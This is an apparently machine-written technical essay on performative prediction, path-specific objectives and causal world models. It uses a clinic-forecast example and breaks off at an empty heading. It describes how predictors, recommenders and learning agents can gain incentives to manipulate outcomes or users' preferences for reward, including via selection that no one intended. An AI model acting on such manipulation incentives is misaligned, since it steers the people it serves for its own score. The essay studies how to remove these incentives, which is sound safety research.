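# Uncertainty about causal structure and uncertainty about parameters in world models used to predict without influence

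## Predictions that change their outcome, and objectives that cut the causal paths

A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a health agency publishes a forecast, $F$, of how many people will visit clinics next week. If $F$ is high, alarmed parents bring in children with mild sore throats, and the number of visits, $Y$, goes up. A forecast that comes true because someone published it is self-fulfilling.

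Training a predictor for accuracy alone can reward this effect, because a frightened public may behave more predictably than a calm one. One remedy is to score each forecast as if the causal path from forecast to alarm to visits did not exist. This score is computed in a learned causal model, so the remedy depends on whether the model includes the paths by which forecasts affect outcomes. There can be uncertainty about the model's parameters (how strongly alarm drives visits) or its structure (whether the forecast causes alarm at all), and common measures of uncertainty mostly cover the parameters.

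### Forecasts that act on their outcome

Something close to the clinic example happened in England in the winter of 2022. On 2 December, the UK Health Security Agency reported that five children under 10 had died from Group A Streptococcus ("Strep A") and told parents whom to contact if they suspected scarlet fever. Searches for "Strep A" jumped the same day from 3% to 63% of their eventual peak. *Dynamics of public health messaging and healthcare activity in children* (Creavin, Kipping and Hay, 2026) found that family doctors' consultations for sore throat in children under 15 nearly tripled within a week, from 54 to 151 per 100,000, which was 356% above the winter average. The study is observational, Strep A infections were rising, and flu and other viruses with similar symptoms may have added to the visits. However, scarlet fever consultations fell slightly over the same week, and attendance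 soon fell back towards normal although the dangerous infections continued. This suggests that the surge in visits came more from worry than from disease.

Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction to machine learning in 2020, for predictions that change the outcome they predict. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" does something instead of describing something. A prediction can be performative without anyone acting in bad faith. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a navigation app sends drivers leaving a concert down the road it predicts to be fastest, and so many follow the advice that the road becomes slow. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken,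 Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds one half. If distancing always prevents the outbreak, and the outbreak always happens without it, every probability the forecaster could publish is wrong.

Even where a correct forecast exists, it may be of little use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that, however strongly predictions influence events, an efficient algorithm can always find calibrated ones, meaning that they agree on average with what then happens. The same paper constructs a case in which a perfectly calibrated predictor explains none of the variation in outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical medical example. A cancer centre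 reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the rule withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy, and because the model had predicted short survival for them, it looks as good after deployment as before.

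Paying forecasters for accuracy does not solve this either. A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster the most, on average, for reporting its true belief, but this guarantee assumes that the report cannot affect the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that without this assumption, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes will happen once the report is made.

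Suppose the clinics have 200 appointments, and visits average 120 with a standard deviation of 15 while the public is calm. A forecast of 200 frightens enough people to fill every appointment, so there are exactly 200 visits. If the penalty is the squared error, the average penalty is $15^2 = 225$ for a forecast of 120 and zero for a forecast of 200. Both forecasts are right on average, but there is an incentive to give the frightening one because fear makes demand easier to predict.

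### Causal models, interventions and posteriors

Removing the incentive takes some vocabulary from the study of causation. A structural causal model consists of variables, an equation for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes, and random noise terms for everything the equations leave out. In the clinic case, let $Z$ be public alarm and let $S$ be the extra staff whom managers roster after reading the forecast. More staff means shorter waits, which also brings people in:

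$$Z = f_Z(F, \varepsilon_Z), \qquad S = f_S(F, \varepsilon_S), \qquad Y = f_Y(Z, S, \varepsilon_Y).$$

A world model, as used here, is a learned model of how a system's variables, including the predictor's own output, produce later outcomes. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, in this case $F \to Z \to Y$ and $F \to S \to Y$. Both are influence paths, which are directed paths from the predictor's published output to the outcome it predicts. Alarm and staffing are mediators, which are variables on such a path.

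An intervention, written $do(F=f)$, replaces whatever process normally produces $F$ with the constant $f$ and leaves every other equation alone. $Y_f$ is the resulting number of visits. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, a 2022 paper on learning such effects from data, describes deploying a predictive model as an intervention in this sense and gives house-price predictions that move sale prices as a documented case. In the same notation, Boeken and colleagues define a correct forecast as one that satisfies $F = P(Y \mid do(F))$, meaning that the forecast distribution equals the distribution that publishing it produces.

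Interventions can also be nested. $Y_{f,\,Z_{f_0}}$ stands for the visits that would occur if the agency published $f$ while alarm stayed at the level it would have reached under another forecast, $f_0$. That combination never occurs in a single week, but a structural causal model can compute it by running the equations twice with the same noise.

Learning a model from data leaves uncertainty about which model is right. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate model $M$ before the data come in, and updates it on the data $D$:

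$$P(M \mid D) \propto P(D \mid M)\,P(M).$$

The result is the posterior. An ensemble, which takes less compute, is a collection of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. A posterior can still mislead. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists a bad prior, too little data and a misspecified class of models among the reasons. The paper proposes approximating a posterior through training that never uses the consequences of the predictor's outputs as a reward.

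### Effects along a chosen path

The forecast affects visits through alarm and through staffing, and only the path through alarm is objectionable. Separating the two requires a path-specific effect, which Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* describes as roughly how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if the change travelled only along that path. The standard example is the birth-control pill, which raises the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy.

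Isolating a causal path by holding the variables on the other paths constant often answers the wrong question, as Pearl (2013) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. A manufacturer wants to know how the drug would perform if it didn't cause headaches. Setting headaches to zero in the model would also remove headaches that have other causes, so the manufacturer needs to deactivate only the path from drug to headache. The same is true of alarm about clinics, because parents may already be frightened by news of a child's death. A fair test of the forecast should leave that fear in place and remove only the fear that the forecast adds.

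Pearl's general definition does this by controlling which inputs each equation receives. Take a model in which $X$ affects $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ affects $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ affects $Y$. The aim is to find the effect of changing $X$ from a reference value $x^*$ to $x$ along the single path $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. Holding $Z$ or $W$ constant would block the very path in question. Instead, the equation for $Z$ receives the new value $x$. The equation for $W$ receives the resulting new $Z$ but the old $x^*$, which blocks the shortcut from $X$ to $W$. The equation for $Y$ receives the new $W$ but the old value of $Z$, written $z^*$, which blocks the shortcut from $Z$ to $Y$. The path-specific effect is the change in $Y$ that remains:

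$$f_Y\big(z^*,\; f_W(f_Z(x,u_Z),\,x^*,\,u_W),\; u_Y\big) - Y_{x^*},$$

where the $u$ terms are noise, identical in both runs. This makes the effect well defined, though data alone may not suffice to estimate it even for someone who knows the graph.

### When a mediator becomes a means

A causal graph also shows which variables a trained system could gain by influencing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs in which one node represents the system's decision and others represent the utility it maximises. The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision $d$ such that expected utility changes when $X$ is given the value it would have had under $d$ while everything else responds to the decision actually taken. In effect, the incentive exists when control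 over $X$ is useful to the system apart from its control over everything else.

They prove in Theorem 18 that a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. The path is necessary because without it, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the utility. To prove the converse, they construct, for any graph with such a path, a model in which the incentive exists. *MONA* (2025), a proposal for preventing multi-step reward hacking, uses this criterion to prove that its agents have no incentive to control states beyond the one their action immediately produces.

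Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a recommender that maximises clicks. The posts it shows influence users' opinions, which in turn influence their clicks, so the system may get more clicks by making users more emotional and therefore easier to predict. They propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. Shifting users' opinions then no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to do it.

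The definition of a control incentive excludes changes a system makes to $X$ as a by-product of pursuing something else, even when those changes are regular and predictable.

### The path-specific objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned Pearl's path-specific effect into a training objective. They call a part of the environment "delicate" if it is both hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and "robust" otherwise. A person's political beliefs are delicate, since few people would trust an engineer to decide which beliefs deserve a high score. Their approach sets no target for the delicate part and removes the agent's incentive to control it.

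A designer defines a path-specific objective by choosing which arrows of the causal graph may carry influence, what the system will do at later steps, and a default action. The objective is the effect on utility, through the permitted arrows only, of taking an action instead of the default. For a published forecast, the default action is a default output, and the objective is a path-cutting objective, which is any objective that scores an output as if its effect along chosen influence paths had been removed.

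In the clinic case the computation goes as follows. Choose a default output $f_0$, say last year's figure of 100, which alarms nobody. Draw values for the noise terms, run the model with $f_0$, and record the level of alarm, $Z_{f_0}$. Then run the model again with the same noise and the candidate forecast $f$. Staffing responds to $f$ as usual, but the equation for visits receives the recorded alarm in place of the alarm that $f$ would cause. Score $f$ against the visits that come out, repeat over many draws, and take the average:

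$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U\big(f,\; Y_{f,\,Z_{f_0}}\big)\big], \qquad U(f,y) = -(f-y)^2.$$

If we leave staffing out of the calculation, the best forecast in the earlier example changes. Alarm stays at its default level, so visits average 120 whatever the forecast. A forecast of 120 still has an expected squared error of 225, while a forecast of 200 has one of $80^2 + 225 = 6{,}625$, so frightening people no longer improves the score.

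The forecast that scores best predicts visits at the default level of alarm, and the real number can differ. If publishing a forecast of 120 visits sent ten extra worried parents to the clinics, the forecast would on average be ten too low, and the objective would not penalize the error. Cutting the causal path through alarm removes the reward for influencing visits that way, but the published forecast can still influence them.

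Proposition 1 of Farquhar and colleagues states the result for a system that acts repeatedly in an environment with delicate and robust parts. Their modified graph drops the arrows to the next delicate state from both the action and the robust state. The second deletion matters because an action can also affect the delicate state indirectly, through the robust state. For example, adding staff may shorten queues, which may calm the public a week later. With both sets of arrows removed, no directed path leads from the action to the delicate state, so by Theorem 18 the modified graph permits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. The objective equals, up to a constant, the ordinary utility computed with the delicate state set to the values it would have had under the default action. A policy that is optimal for the objective is therefore optimal in the modified model and has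 that model's incentives.

Someone still has to supply the values under the default. The authors suggest three ways:

- A policy baseline simulates how the delicate state would evolve if the system followed some trusted default policy. They consider this the most principled choice, and it needs a good simulator of the whole system.
- A state baseline skips the policy and applies a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself, for example that public alarm fades by a certain fraction each week.
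- A fixed state freezes the delicate state at its current value, which is reasonable when little would have changed anyway.

Whatever the method, the supplied value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive returns. If the supplied values follow the system's actual behaviour, the formula becomes the ordinary objective again.

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state can also withstand unintended influence, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives any amount of clumsy handling. They offer no method for proving that a real system is stable. Other researchers use impact measures, which directly penalise change in the delicate state. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) write in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* that impact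 measures try to avoid changing the state, while path-specific objectives "don't try to change" it.

### Barging and recommending

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in two simulated environments. In the smaller one, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The short route earns more than the long one, which takes time and earns little, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

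| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a return of 10. The paper's "oracle" return adds a reward of −11 for barging, to represent what the designers really want. The ordinary agent's oracle return is $10 - 11 = -1$, while an agent that takes the long way gets 1.

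The path-specific agent does not take the penalty into account. With a fixed-state baseline, it evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Under that assumption, the short way achieves nothing even if the agent barges, so the agent goes the long way and earns 1.

The authors then gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of taking a random action at each step, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. When this happens, the current state is "river", the fixed baseline takes that value, and the agent goes the short way for a reward of 10. Its average return is 1.43, or 0.9 on the oracle measure. The authors regard this behaviour as desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changed circumstances but has no reason to cause them. However, the objective does not penalise the accident. The authors acknowledge that a designer could simply penalise barging in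 a world this small, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody can specify the penalty.

The second environment, by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, simulates content recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose an article type for each arriving user and receive a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks that have made their users' tastes more predictable, even if no network was trained to do so.

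The authors treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They changed only the score used for selection, which they computed using preferences from one of the three baselines. The fixed-state baseline used the users' starting preferences. The policy baseline simulated the preferences that would follow from uniformly random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user's favourite type gained a little at every step.

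Over 100 random seeds, preferences drifted less from their starting point under all three versions than under selection on raw clicks. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as intended. An earlier remedy by Krueger and colleagues, which moves the networks to a different environment at each step, produced less drift at first but more by the end, because the swapping eventually made the networks more accurate.

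Accuracy also explains why drift continued under the path-specific objective. In the simulation, users become more interested in anything they see, so even random recommendations shift their tastes a little. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows users their favourite topic, which shifts their tastes faster, even without an incentive to change them. Preferences in this environment are not stable in the paper's sense, and cutting the path removed only the part of the drift that came from selection.

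### The graph behind the cut

In both experiments the environment was a program, so researchers could read its causal graph from the rules. An agency that publishes forecasts must instead learn a world model from records of past forecasts, searches, staffing and visits, or rely on experts to draw the graph. Everitt and colleagues note that their analysis requires the causal relationships to be known, which they consider easier when those relationships follow from the system's design. Public reaction to a forecast does not follow from the system's design. Farquhar and colleagues list "graph discovery" among the open difficulties of their method, since in real settings it is unclear even which variables to distinguish.

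The proof of Proposition 1 deletes arrows from a given graph and shows that no path remains in that graph from the action to the delicate state. If a forecast also affects clinic demand by a route that the model omits, the proof does not delete that route, and the proposition guarantees nothing about the incentives that the real system creates.

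## What happens when the model leaves out an influence path

An omitted path is an influence path that exists in the world but not in the model. The cut still works with some omissions and fails with others, depending on where the missing effect appears in the fitted model and whether predictors are scored in the model or in the world. A small linear version of the clinic case, with illustrative numbers, is enough to work this out.

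### A forecast with two forbidden paths

Suppose a high forecast raises clinic visits in two ways: it alarms parents, and it prompts family doctors to refer more patients. Let $M$ be the number of referrals, half of which lead to a visit:

$$Z = 0.5F, \qquad M = 0.4F, \qquad Y = X + 0.6Z + 0.5M.$$

$X$ is the number of visits not caused by the forecast, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 15. Each unit added to the forecast adds $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$ visits through alarm and $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$ through referrals. The designers permit influence through hospital staffing but not through alarm or referrals. Managers roster more staff after a high forecast, but in this example staffing does not affect visits.

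If the default forecast is 100, alarm is 50, referrals are 40, and visits average $70 + 30 + 20 = 120$. A correct cut holds alarm and referrals at those levels whatever the candidate forecast $f$ is, so the best forecast is 120. Without a cut, visits average $70 + 0.5f$, and the forecast that matches this average is 140.

Retained influence is the effect of the output on the outcome that remains after the cut. Here it is the change in average visits per unit of forecast, with the cut mediators at their default values:

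$$r = \frac{d}{df}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{f,\,Z_{f_0},\,M_{f_0}}\big] = 0.$$

Designers can calculate $r$ only in their learned model. In an invented example, we can also apply the same cut to the true equations and compare the results.

### Wrong strengths in the right graph

The first case is a parametric error, where the graph is right but the model has alarm rising by 0.4 per unit of forecast instead of 0.5. The model therefore puts alarm at 40 under the default forecast. The equation for visits uses that 40 for every candidate forecast, so the path through alarm is still fully removed and $r$ is still zero. The error affects only the baseline. Visits at the default are $70 + 24 + 20 = 114$, and the best forecast is six too low.

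Theorem 18, the criterion that Everitt and colleagues proved for control incentives, depends on whether a directed path exists, not on how strong it is. They regard this as both a strength and a weakness, because the criterion can be applied without knowing the parameter values but can't distinguish a strong incentive from a weak one.

### Past forecasts in the baseline

A structural error can be just as mild. Suppose the model includes alarm and its effect on visits but lacks the arrow from forecast to alarm. If the designers have still listed alarm as a mediator to cut, the objective uses a fixed level of alarm in the equation for visits, which blocks the path from forecast through alarm to visits.

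Choosing the level of alarm is difficult because a model without the arrow treats alarm as unrelated to forecasts and takes its ordinary level from the records. If the agency's past forecasts averaged 140, alarm in those records averaged 70. The baseline is then $70 + 42 + 20 = 132$, which is twelve visits above the true figure for the default because the recorded alarm includes the effect of past forecasts.

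Everitt and colleagues raise this problem for the click model used to reward their recommender. Its predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw only that post.

Contamination can also build up over repeated training, even when the objective never rewards influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change the environment, which then supplies the data for the next round of training. If the agency refits its model every winter and takes the previous winter's alarm and referrals as the default, each winter's best forecast is 70 plus half of the last one. Starting from 120, the forecasts rise to 130, 135, 137.5 and so on towards 140, the forecast the agency would have reached without any cut.

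In the worst case, another coefficient absorbs the forecast's influence. Suppose laboratory reports reveal $X$, and the agency has always published $F = 2X$. Average visits were then $X + 0.5 \times 2X = 2X$, so the forecasts were right on average. A model that leaves out the forecast and predicts $2X$ visits fits the records as well as the true equations do.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* contains a linear example with the same ambiguity and derives the resulting increase in error. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the forecast's effect on the outcome. When the agency changes its forecasting rule, the expected squared error of a model that ignores the forecast rises by $\alpha^2$ times the mean squared difference between the old and new forecasts. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $X = 70$, changing the forecast from 140 to 120 adds $0.5^2 \times 20^2 = 100$ to the squared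 error, because the model predicts 140 visits and only 130 occur.

### Referrals missing from the model

Now let the model have alarm right but contain no referrals at all. The objective holds alarm at its default, and in the model nothing else connects forecast to visits, so the calculated retained influence is zero. In the true equations, holding alarm alone at its default gives

$$Y = X + 30 + 0.20f.$$

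The true retained influence is 0.20, or two fifths of the original effect.

An optimiser that works only inside the model has no incentive to exploit the omitted path. If the records come from weeks in which the agency published the default forecast, the model's constant term includes the usual number of referrals, and the best forecast is 120, the same as under a correct cut. Publishing 120 instead of 100 then brings in ten extra people, six through alarm and four through referrals. Both effects are unintended. The designers know about alarm, so they can measure it and ask whether the public can withstand a little more of it, but they have no reason to ask the same about referrals.

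Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, formalize the claim that an absent path creates no incentive. They define intention relative to an agent's own causal model, which may differ from the true one. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would no longer have reason to prefer that action once an alternative was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he didn't intend to cause it by running over the pedestrian.

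This protection holds only if the model leaves out the path in every form. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post, points out that a predictor without any model of itself can still produce self-fulfilling predictions if its world model contains a source whose predictions always seem to come true. If the predictor revises its forecast until it matches the forecast's predicted consequences, it is searching for a fixed point. In the clinic example, that search could go through 130, 135 and 137.5 to 140 in a single computation, without retraining.

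### Where the missing effect goes

The records still include the visits that referrals cause, so those visits affect the fitted model. *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* gives the standard formula for a regression that leaves out a relevant variable. Each included variable's coefficient shifts by an amount that depends on the missing variable's effect and on the correlation between the missing variable and the included one, after adjusting for the other included variables.

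Leaving out referrals sometimes shifts the coefficient on alarm in a way that happens to compensate for the omission. If alarm and referrals both vary only with the forecast, then $M = 0.8Z$ throughout the records, and a regression on alarm alone gives alarm a coefficient of $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.0$ instead of 0.6. Holding alarm at its default then removes the whole effect of 0.50, including the part that travels through referrals. This compensation weakens when alarm also has other causes, such as news of a child's death, because alarm and referrals then no longer move together.

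The model can also create a misrouted path, where it assigns the omitted path's real effect to a path that the designers permit. Suppose managers add one shift for every ten forecast visits, so that $S = 0.1F$ and referrals are always four times the number of extra shifts. In records where alarm also varies for other reasons, a regression on alarm and staffing estimates alarm's effect correctly. But because each referral changes visits by 0.5, the regression gives staffing a coefficient of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ visits per shift, when the true figure is zero.

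Because influence through staffing is allowed, the objective keeps the 0.20. Predicted visits are now $100 + 0.20f$, and the best forecast moves from 120 to 125. A forecast of 130 is now only four too high, instead of ten under a correct cut, because the score counts the visits that the forecast itself produces. An optimiser inside the model will use this, although nobody chose to allow influence through referrals.

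The model can also misroute an effect into a direct arrow from forecast to visits. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) explain in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that "direct" in this field refers to every pathway except those through the mediator under study. In a model where alarm is the only mediator, the direct effect of 0.20 consists entirely of referrals. Designers who cut only the paths they name leave this effect in place. They can remove it by permitting only named paths and holding everything else at the default. This second rule seems safer, since an omitted path then survives only if the model attributes its effect to something on the permitted list, but it also removes any useful influence the designers forgot to name.

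Reversing an arrow has the same effect as omitting it. Packed waiting rooms probably alarm parents, so a model might contain an arrow from visits to alarm instead of one from alarm to visits. In that model, alarm is not on any path from the forecast to visits, so holding it at its default does not change the prediction. A wrongly added arrow does less harm if the designers cut it, because no real path runs along it, though cutting it may reduce accuracy.

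Real effects don't add up as neatly as these. Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives its effect only in a linear model without interactions, as Daniel and colleagues note. They consider two mediators, the first of which can affect the second, so there are four paths from cause to outcome. Each path's effect has eight versions, depending on the values of the other quantities, and there are 24 ways to divide the total effect among the paths. The influence retained after the cut can therefore depend on the default output. Suppose alarmed parents are more likely to act on a referral, which adds a term $0.002\,ZM$ to the equation for visits. With alarm at 50, the retained influence through referrals is 0.24. A default forecast of 200 would put alarm at 100 and raise the retained influence to 0.28.

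The effects of omitted paths can also cancel. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* examines a method that separates the effects of age, calendar period and birth cohort by modelling the mediators of each. In its simulations, the bias from leaving out a mediator depended on the size of the omitted pathway relative to the included ones, and biases of opposite sign could offset each other. In the clinic example, if a high forecast also persuaded some patients to avoid crowded clinics, with an effect of −0.20, the overall retained influence would be zero, but the forecast would still change who gets treated.

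### Scores from the model and scores from the world

So far the optimiser has worked only inside the model. Much of the research on performative prediction deals with predictors whose success depends on real outcomes. It uses a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which Kehrenberg and colleagues define as the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. *Performative Prediction* (2023) splits the expected loss of a new model $\theta$, compared with a current model $\phi$, into two parts:

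$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

The learning term measures how well the new model predicts under present conditions. The steering term measures how much the model's loss changes because deploying it changes the data.

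Under present conditions, the default forecast is 100 and visits average 120. A forecast of 120 has a learning term of $15^2 = 225$. Publishing it raises average visits to 130, so steering adds 100 and the total is 325. A forecast of 140 has a learning term of $20^2 + 225 = 625$. Publishing it raises average visits to 140, so steering subtracts 400 and the total is 225. Ranking the two forecasts by their errors after publication therefore favors 140.

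If the model leaves out an influence path entirely, that path adds nothing to the steering term inside the model, because the simulated visits don't respond along it. But when the score uses real outcomes, the steering term comes from the real world, whether or not the model contains the path.

Designers can apply the cut to real outcomes too. They measure alarm after publication and subtract $0.6 \times (Z - 50)$ from the number of visits to estimate how many would have occurred at the default level of alarm. They do the same for referrals if the model includes them. The last column of the table shows the best forecast under this corrected score.

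| Error in the model | Retained influence in the model | Retained influence in the true equations | Best forecast inside the model | Best forecast on corrected real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Forecast's effect on alarm too weak | 0 | 0 | 114 | 114 |
| No arrow from forecast to alarm, but alarm still cut | 0 | 0 | 132 | 132 |
| Referrals missing | 0 | 0.20 | 120 | 125 |
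| Effect of referrals attributed to staffing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 125 | 125 |

The two kinds of training differ only in the row where the model leaves out referrals. In that row, the correction removes the effect of alarm from the score but leaves the effect of referrals. Omitting a path therefore doesn't undermine the cut as long as real outcomes don't affect which forecasts win, though it can still harm the public. If the model wrongly places a path in a permitted channel, the cut fails under both kinds of training.

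Using real outcomes also makes some parametric errors matter. If the model puts alarm's effect on visits at 0.5 instead of the true value of 0.6, the correction subtracts too little and leaves a retained influence of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. If the outcomes came from the model, the same error would shift only the baseline.

Omitting the path makes a difference of only five visits here because influence in this example changes only the average. If referrals could fill every appointment after a forecast of 200, as alarm did in the earlier example, the expected squared error would again fall to zero, and cutting the path through alarm would not prevent this.

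Other work on performative prediction assumes that errors of this kind will occur. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) describes misspecified models of the feedback as unavoidable and notes that existing proofs of optimality assume a well-specified one. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, look for predictors that perform well even when the true distribution map differs from the assumed one. Both papers aim for the lowest loss after deployment, so steering outcomes to reduce that loss counts as success. A wrong map makes the predictor worse in their setting, but under a path-cutting objective it can also change what training rewards.

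### Selection without a model of influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection can find an influence path that the learner does not model. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learning algorithm would tend to find that behaviour given enough capacity and experience.

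In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the right prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. The learner gives up a little accuracy now for more later. It has no world model, so every influence path is missing. It adjusts its two predictions by ordinary gradient descent on the current squared error.

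Learners trained with gradient descent alone almost never found the trick. Population-based training adds an outer loop that replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, the same kind of selection as in the recommender simulation. With this loop and large populations, the learners often exploited the trick, even though each one was still minimising its immediate error. Larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements led to more failures.

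An outer loop isn't always necessary. In a second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns a higher immediate reward but lowers the next one. Krueger and colleagues trained Q-learning, a standard algorithm, on immediate rewards only, and in three of five runs it settled on cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In their explanation, an agent that cooperates now usually cooperated on the previous move too, so the estimated value of cooperating includes a benefit that the earlier move produced. This resembles a misrouted path, because the effect of one action is attributed to another.

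Better predictors were more prone to the problem. In the recommender simulation, population-based training caused more drift in users than ordinary training did, but only at accuracies above 60%. At low accuracy it caused less. A weak predictor might therefore pass a test for this behaviour that a stronger successor would fail.

Selection on real outcomes is easy to introduce by accident. An agency might train three forecasting models entirely on simulated data, use all three for a winter, and keep the one with the smallest errors. If the models publish forecasts of 120, 125 and 140 in comparable weeks, their expected squared errors are 325, about 281 and 225, so the agency keeps the third, which is the most influential. A single choice among three creates only weak selection pressure, but the pressure grows as the agency repeats the comparison with more candidates. The training condition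 that Bengio and colleagues propose explicitly excludes this case, because it also bars deployment outcomes from affecting the choice of future predictors.

Ward and colleagues propose checking whether a finished system exploits a path by guaranteeing the suspected outcome and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. This doesn't require looking at its internal model. They apply the idea to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of one such agent, it still ran to the end, which suggests that getting the coin wasn't its aim. The equivalent for a forecaster would be to fix the number of referrals in advance, tell the forecaster that it is fixed, and see whether the forecast changes. A change would suggest that the forecaster had been counting on its influence over referrals,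 although an honest forecaster might also change its forecast because it had learned something about demand. Designers whose model omits referrals may not think to test for them.

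## What ensembles and Bayesian dynamics models measure, and what they miss

A world model's own uncertainty may not reveal that its designers left out referrals. For a learned dynamics model, which predicts a system's next state from its present one, the usual measure of uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. Networks that all lack the same influence path can still agree closely.

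### How disagreement becomes an uncertainty estimate

The standard design is the probabilistic ensemble, which a 2018 planning method called PETS made popular. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form. The networks share inputs and an architecture, but each trains on its own bootstrap sample, a random draw from the original records in which some weeks appear more than once and others not at all. For each state and action, network $e$ outputs a mean $\mu_e$ and a variance $\sigma_e^2$ for the next state. In the clinic case, the action is the forecast and the next state includes the number of visits.

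If the $E$ networks count equally, the variance of the combined prediction has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\sigma_e^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation that would remain however many records the agency collected. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and is estimated by the variance of the networks' means. Suppose three networks predict 118, 120 and 122 visits after a forecast of 100, each with a standard deviation of 15. The aleatoric variance is 225 and the epistemic variance is 2.7. After a forecast of 300, which the agency has never published, they might predict 150, 180 and 240, and the epistemic variance would rise to 1,400.

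A deep ensemble is simpler still. All its members train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the records. A Bayesian neural network instead starts from a prior over the weights $w$ and averages predictions over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) define epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about the model's true parameters. Nobody can compute the posterior over those parameters exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. They rate deep ensembles as the gold standard among practical methods.

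### Penalties for disagreement

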